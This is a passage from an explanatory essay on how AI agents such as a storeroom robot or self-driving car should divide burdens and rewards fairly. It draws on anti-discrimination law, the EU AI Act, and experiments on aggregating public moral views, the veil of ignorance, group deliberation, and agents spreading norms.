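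The designer can also correct the data by adding a copy of every decision with the workers' sexes swapped. If the man got the heavier load in 60 of 100 original decisions, the woman gets it in 60 of the 100 copies, so each sex gets it half the time overall. But if the man was also the taller worker in every pair and the copies leave height unchanged, the taller worker still gets the heavier load 60 percent of the time, so the model can learn the old bias as a rule about height.

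The designer should compare average shares as well as run the swap test. If men still carry more heavy boxes, she can check whether measured lifting ability explains the difference. In close cases, the robot can have workers take turns without knowing anyone's sex.

### The case for age in medicine

Age is harder to dismiss than sex when hospitals allocate scarce treatments. Bonnefon and colleagues note that kidney-exchange algorithms may consider a patient's age along with waiting time, travel distance and the chance of finding another donor. Most people surveyed by Freedman and colleagues supported considering age.

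One argument for giving a kidney to a younger patient is that they will usually live longer with it. This argument uses age as a proxy for survival, which a doctor may be able to predict more accurately from the patient's health. Women also live longer than men on average, so a hospital that cared only about expected years of life would have a reason to favour a woman over a man of the same age, and most people would not accept that.

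Another argument treats age as relevant in itself. A 70-year-old has already had 40 more years of life than a 30-year-old, who may never get them. Philosophers call this the fair innings argument. It resembles maximin applied to whole lives, because the person who would otherwise have the shortest life gets priority. An age rule also differs from a sex rule because most people are both young and old at some point in their lives. Someone who had to choose a policy without knowing their own age might accept a lower priority at 70 in return for a higher one at 30.

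The older patient can reply that she needs the kidney just as urgently and would lose all the life she has left. She may also have spent decades in poor health, in which case her age is a poor measure of how good her life has been. And if the hospital introduces the rule when she is already 70, she is disadvantaged by it without having benefited from it when she was young. These objections are strongest against an absolute priority for the young, and weaker against a rule that uses age only to break ties between patients with similar prospects.

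Bonnefon and colleagues describe an approach in which policymakers may follow a public consensus when experts have reasonable grounds to disagree, but only if that consensus persists when the question is asked in different ways and does not reflect prejudice. Support for saving the young in car crashes doesn't clearly meet those conditions. Support for considering age in transplants might, but researchers would need to test it by giving people the option of treating patients equally. Hospital staff also know their patients' ages and have time to consider exceptions, whereas a car has to estimate a stranger's age in a fraction of a second.

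### What the law allows

In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving issued a rule (rule 9) that prohibits any distinction based on personal features, such as age, when an accident is unavoidable. Awad and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the strong preference for saving children among Moral Machine participants. They warn of a backlash if a car sacrifices a child, though they do not argue that policymakers must follow the preference. The rule does not settle whether designers may program a car to save the larger number of people.

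In the European Union, a storeroom robot that assigned work or pay by sex would come under Directive 2006/54/EC, which prohibits sex discrimination in employment. Directive 2000/78/EC prohibits age discrimination at work, but it lets member states allow differences in treatment that are appropriate and necessary to achieve a legitimate aim. Both directives also cover indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. A rule about height could therefore be unlawful even if the robot never recorded anyone's sex.

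Using sex as a proxy for risk can be unlawful even when the statistics are accurate, as an EU ruling on insurance shows. Directive 2004/113/EC, which covers goods and services, originally let member states allow insurers to charge men and women different premiums if reliable data showed a difference in risk. In its 2011 *Test-Achats* ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down this exemption with effect from December 21, 2012. The court objected that the exemption had no time limit and so worked against the directive's goal of equal treatment.

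The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those that allocate tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits. Developers must, for example, examine their training data for possible biases and design the systems so that people can oversee them. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as employment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Laws against discrimination at work already apply, so the storeroom's owner cannot wait until then to deal with bias.

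## Does matching people's norms make an agent's divisions just?

Laws against discrimination rule out some divisions, but they don't tell a storeroom robot whether to pay Ana and Ben equally, by output or by effort. One answer is that the robot should do whatever the workers themselves consider fair. The argument for this has four steps:

1. People disagree about what justice requires.
2. Designers have no special authority to settle the disagreement.
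3. An agent that affects people should be answerable to them.
4. The agent should therefore follow norms that those people share.

The first three steps are plausible, but they don't show that the resulting divisions are just. They concern who may decide, and a group with the right to decide can still decide wrongly. At most, they show that a division is legitimate, meaning that the people it affects have reason to accept it even if they would have chosen another.

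A robot also does not have to copy workers' habits to be answerable to them. It is answerable if they can inspect its rule, object to its decisions and vote to replace it. The more people disagree about justice, the less likely they are to share a norm that the robot could follow.

### Several answers from the same opinions

Suppose the storeroom workers disagree about Ana and Ben's bonus in the same proportions as the students in Cappelen and colleagues' study. Then 43 percent would divide it by effort (80 dollars for Ana), 40 percent equally (60 dollars) and 17 percent by output (40 dollars). A robot that follows the most popular view pays her 80 dollars. One that uses the median of the workers' answers pays her 60, and one that uses the mean pays her about 65.

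Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that society has no single combined view for an AI to follow. Designers must decide whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). The choice of whose views count can change the result by itself. A self-driving car that learned how fast to drive from its passengers might save them time but expose other people to more pollution. In the storeroom, the designer must decide whether the views of customers and next year's workers count.

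A designer can't leave these decisions to the AI or to a vote, because someone has to set up the first vote. Baum gives the example of women in the United States and elsewhere, who gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Saying that crowds judge better than individuals doesn't help either, because "better" requires a standard that doesn't come from the crowd. Designers who use this defence are relying on the kind of moral judgment they hoped to avoid by following society.

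A designer can still make these choices openly. She can try several ways of combining the workers' answers and see whether they give the same result. If they don't, the workers could choose a method before anyone knows whom it will favour.

### Filtering out prejudice

A norm can be wrong even if everyone shares it. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, point out that views about the subordinate role of women were once widespread. They also reject the opposite extreme, in which experts ignore public opinion, because moral theories conflict and rest partly on the intuitions of a few philosophers. Those philosophers' judgments also vary with the wording of a question.

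Their alternative has two stages. Researchers first collect people's opinions and discard answers that depend on mood, wording or the order of the questions. Policymakers then compare the remaining opinions with several moral theories, with help from ethicists, lawyers, other experts and members of the public. They reject a preference that most reasonable theories oppose, however popular it is. Public opinion has the most influence where reasonable theories disagree.

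Savulescu and colleagues apply the method to preferences about whom a self-driving car should save:

| Preference | Strict equality (Kantian) | Greatest total well-being (utilitarian) | Choice from behind the veil (contractualist) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More people over fewer | Opposes | Supports | Supports |
| Young over old | Opposes | Supports | Probably supports, at least for large age gaps |
| Women over men | Opposes | Opposes | Opposes |
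| People without a disability over people with one | Opposes | Depends on how the disability affects well-being | May support if the disability is very severe |

The preference for women fails under all three theories, so the car should ignore it. Two theories and most of the public support the preference for saving more people, so there is a strong case for letting it shape policy. In the storeroom, the same method would rule out giving heavy boxes to men just because they are men. It would probably let the workers choose between paying by effort and paying by output, since reasonable theories differ on that.

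The screening stage is difficult because survey data can seem robust and still depend on the options offered. Savulescu and colleagues considered the Moral Machine data fairly robust, partly because players responded similarly to pictures and written descriptions. But Bigman and Gray found that almost everyone chose to treat men and women equally when the survey offered that option. Comparing the responses with moral theories would have caught the apparent preference for one sex over the other anyway, but it might not catch an error that agrees with a popular theory.

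The result also depends on which theories the policymakers consult. Savulescu and colleagues favour those that philosophers take seriously. They admit they have no ready method for cases in which some theories support a widespread intuition and others reject it. A later paper, *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, concedes that it is still unclear when to revise the theory and when to revise the intuition.

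People can also grow used to an unfair share. If Ana has earned less than Ben for the same work for ten years, she may call 40 dollars out of 100 fair because she expects nothing better. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference. Screening might not detect it, because her answer could be careful, stable and unaffected by wording. Erkut and colleagues found that people describe a norm the same way whether they gain or lose from it, but the losers may have grown used to the norm.

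The storeroom's owner could ask Ana what a new colleague should earn for the same work, or show her what other storerooms pay. If Ana still thinks 40 dollars is fair, a designer who overrides her is claiming to understand her interests better than she does, and needs a stronger reason for that claim than disagreement with her answer.

### Rights that a majority cannot remove

Suppose ten workers have to make 250 ladder climbs a year between them, and seven vote that the three newest should make every climb. Each new worker would climb about 83 times a year, compared with 25 if everyone took turns. The vote accurately records what most workers want, but it gives the newest workers no reason to accept the result except that they are outnumbered.

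One remedy is to fix some rights before anyone votes, as Rawls's theory does. His first principle, quoted in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, gives everyone an equal right to basic liberties, and he did not allow a society to trade these for economic gains. A designer could give every worker a right to refuse more than 40 climbs a year. The three newest would then make at most 120 climbs, and the other seven would share the remaining 130, or about 19 each.

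The limit prevents the worst result, but the newest workers still climb more than twice as often as the others. A right to equal treatment, unless there is a relevant reason for a difference, would protect them more. The workers would then have to decide which reasons are relevant, such as whether new staff's need for practice counts. Rights don't end the disagreement about fairness, but they prevent a majority from settling all of it in its own favour. An agent that learns from votes, like the referee that Koster and colleagues trained, needs the same limits.

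### Choosing a principle without knowing one's position

Another way to protect a minority is to have people choose a rule before they know whether they will be in the minority. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, proposed using this method, called the veil of ignorance, to select general principles for AI instead of collecting judgments about individual cases. People can understand and debate a principle more easily than a data set of thousands of choices.

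Weidinger, McKee, Gabriel and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in five online studies with 2,508 people in Britain, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus, and some fields had many more trees than others. Participants chose between two principles for an AI assistant. Under the first, it would collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. Under the second, it would collect as many trees as possible, which helped the players who already had the best fields. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, while others chose from behind the veil, without knowing which field they had.

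The table shows how much the veil increased the odds of choosing to help the worst-off:

| Study | People | Version of the task | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Written description | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Live video game | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew that the other players were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
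| 5 | 235 | Principles had only the labels "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

If half of the people who knew their field chose to help the worst-off, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72 percent of those behind the veil did so. The two largest studies give similar figures, so the first study's odds ratio of 9.3 is probably too high.

The researchers also tested whether people would stand by their choice. After the harvest, each participant received a new random field and said which principle they would want in another, hypothetical round. In study 2, among people who had benefited from the worst-off principle but would now lose by it, 66 percent of those who had chosen behind the veil kept the principle, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their field. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest and would now lose by it, only 29 percent of the veil group and 33 percent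 of the others kept their choice.

The gap between 66 and 30 percent may exist mainly because the veil keeps selfish choices out of the data, so it doesn't prove that the veil made anyone more committed to fairness. Many people who knew they had a poor field probably chose the worst-off principle because it benefited them, so they dropped it when their field improved. Nobody behind the veil could choose for that reason. Keeping selfish choices out of the data would still be useful to a designer.

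Participants' explanations suggest that fairness mattered more than fear of a bad result. In study 1, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for 51 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, by one statistical measure, compared with 6.5 percent for general attitudes to risk and 2.5 percent or less for political views. But this comparison favours fairness, because people mentioned it when explaining the choice that the researchers were trying to predict, while the risk questions were general. People also chose the worst-off principle more often behind the veil when they knew that the other players were bots, which do not benefit from fair treatment.

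The failure of study 5 raises another doubt. Weidinger and colleagues think it failed because people reason less about morality when they see only charts and labels. The word "disadvantaged" may also have hinted at the approved answer in the other studies. With 196 people left after exclusions, study 5 could have missed a moderate effect.

The stakes were low, with a maximum harvest bonus of 1.50 pounds, and participants could choose between only two principles. The researchers add in PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023) that results may differ in other regions and for uses of AI other than harvesting.

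A longer list of principles might have produced a different winner. In *What experiments can teach us about justice and impartiality*, Allard and Cova describe a 1987 experiment by Norman Frohlich and colleagues in which groups chose among four principles without knowing their future income class. Of 29 groups, 25 chose to maximize average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, and none chose maximin. Among storeroom plans B (6, 9), C (5, 13) and D (4, 16), the principle most groups chose selects B if the guaranteed minimum is 6, C if it is 5 and D if it is 4, so the workers would still have to agree on the minimum.

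Different ways of making people impartial can also lead to different choices. Allard and Cova cite a study in which people who divided things as uninvolved spectators chose more equal divisions than people behind the veil of ignorance. The veil can remove one source of bias, but it doesn't identify a single just rule. Weidinger and colleagues say that evidence of this kind cannot conclusively settle which principles AI should follow.

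### Second thoughts after a discussion

If people's first answers can be careless or selfish, a designer might give more weight to what they think after discussing the question. Ueshima and Kameda, in *Deliberation Enhances Endorsements of the “Maximin” Allocation*, tested the effect of discussion on 322 students at Hokkaido University in Japan. Each student first worked alone on 40 problems like those in Kameda's 2016 experiment, choosing an equal, a maximin or a greatest-total division among three strangers. Some students then met in pairs and agreed on answers to 5 or 12 of the problems, while others reconsidered the same number alone. Everyone then solved all 40 again alone.

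After discussing problems in pairs, students chose maximin more often and the most equal option less often. Thinking alone did not have this effect. The change extended to problems the pairs had not discussed and was still present five months later among students who took part in a follow-up.

One student's remarks suggest why. The student usually chose the most equal amounts, but made an exception when the lowest amount was below 200 yen, out of pity for the poorest recipient. Someone who reasons this way may prefer plan A, which gives two workers 5 each, to plan B, which gives them 6 and 9, believing that equality protects the worse-off worker, even though that worker gets less under A. A conversation partner can point this out. Students changed their answers more when their conversation moved directly between the lowest amount and the inequality of the amounts. Mentioning the lowest amount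 more often made no clear difference.

The students seem to have corrected a mistake by their own standards, which is a good reason to prefer their later answers. It doesn't show that everyone who values equality is confused, because a person with a different view of justice could understand that A leaves both workers worse off and still prefer it.

Another experiment seems to show the opposite effect, but both are consistent with discussion drawing attention to the worst-off. In *How group deliberation shapes distributional preferences*, Ferreira, Schokkaert and Tarroux (2026) had 240 people in Lyon rank seven ways to divide money within groups of five. The most unequal option gave the members 26.50, 16, 11, 5 and 1.50 euros, a total of 60. The most equal gave everyone 11, a total of 55. In the groups that had a ten-minute online chat, the share who ranked full equality first rose from 46%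 to 65%. Full equality was also the maximin option, meaning it gave the worst-off member the most.

Ferreira and colleagues then moved people to new groups, with whom they had not chatted, and asked them to rank the options again. The table shows how closely their rankings matched a fully egalitarian one, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Position in the group | Before the chat | After the chat | In a new group |
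|---|---|---|---|
| Two richest members | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Middle member, who always got 11 euros | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Two poorest members | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The richest members lost most of their new concern for equality when they changed groups. The researchers attribute this mainly to members identifying with the people they had chatted with, though some may also have felt bound by what they had said. The middle members, who had nothing to gain or lose, mostly kept their new views. But only 35 of them were in the chat groups, and the rise from their first ranking to their last narrowly missed statistical significance.

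Discussion can also help a majority organize against a minority. In *Discussion and Fairness in a Laboratory Voting Experiment* (Woon, Jang and colleagues, 2023), 80 people voted in groups of five on how to divide money. When the choice was between one equal and one unequal division, 67 percent of those who would gain from inequality voted for equality after a chat, compared with 45 percent without one. When there were five unequal options, each favouring a different majority, groups without a chat nearly always settled on equality. Groups with a chat used it to form majorities and chose unequal divisions more often.

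A designer should therefore not assume that an opinion is better just because people have discussed it. If the storeroom's owner holds a meeting about the rota, she should have people discuss general rules before they know which shifts they will get. Some weeks later, she could ask each worker privately about new cases. If a worker still holds the same view and can explain it, that view deserves more weight than a first reaction.

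### When people copy the agent

The argument for matching assumes that norms exist before the agent arrives, but people may also learn norms from the divisions an agent makes. Santos, Pacheco and colleagues (2019) studied this possibility in *Evolution of Collective Fairness in Hybrid Populations of Humans and Agents*, using a group version of the ultimatum game. A proposer makes an offer to several responders. If enough of them accept, the responders share the offer equally. Otherwise, nobody gets anything.

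The researchers first asked 400 people what they would offer and accept. In groups of ten, the average offer was 27 percent of the money when only one responder had to accept, and 35 percent when all nine did. These people played only with one another.

Santos and colleagues then simulated a population of 100 players who learned by imitation. Fair players offered 60 percent and rejected low offers, generous players offered 60 percent and accepted anything, and selfish players offered 10 percent and accepted anything. An offer passed if five of the nine responders accepted it. Almost everyone ended up selfish. But when ten of the players were agents that always played fair, more than 80 percent of the population played fair in the long run.

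The way players imitate one another explains much of this. Each compares payoffs with another player and copies that player with probability

P(copy) = 1 / (1 + e^(own payoff − other player's payoff))

While low offers usually pass, a selfish proposer keeps 90 percent of the money and a fair one keeps 40. Each player proposes in only one game in ten, so the selfish player earns an average of 0.05 more per game. This makes a fair player copy a selfish one 51 percent of the time, while a selfish player copies a fair one 49 percent of the time. That small difference is enough for selfishness to spread when everyone can change. The ten agents never change, but others can copy them, which is enough to make fairness spread instead. Once fair players are common, they also start to block low offers.

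The result depends on players who respond only weakly to money. Santos and colleagues found similar results when they doubled the strength of this response, but even then a selfish player would copy a fair one about 47.5 percent of the time. They did not test whether real people copy artificial agents in this way.

If people learn norms from what agents do, agents could spread an unfair norm as easily as a fair one. Suppose the workers in a storeroom assign half of the heavy loads and give 60 percent of them to men, while a robot that copies the workers' most common choice assigns the other half and gives them all to men. A new worker will see men carry 80 percent of the heavy loads and may conclude that this is how the storeroom works. If the designer later retrains the robot on the workers' choices, she may find a stronger preference for giving heavy loads to men and think the robot was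 right.

Others could try to shift norms deliberately. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), warns that people could manipulate society's values to influence an AI that follows those values. In the storeroom, a manager could have the robot reward long hours for a year and then cite the workers' new habits as their norm.

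To detect such changes, the owner should record workers' views before the robot arrives and compare their later answers with those of workers who have never used one. She may still want the robot to promote a fairer norm, as the agents did in the simulation. But if designers have no special authority to decide what is fair, she needs the workers' agreement before using the robot to change their minds.
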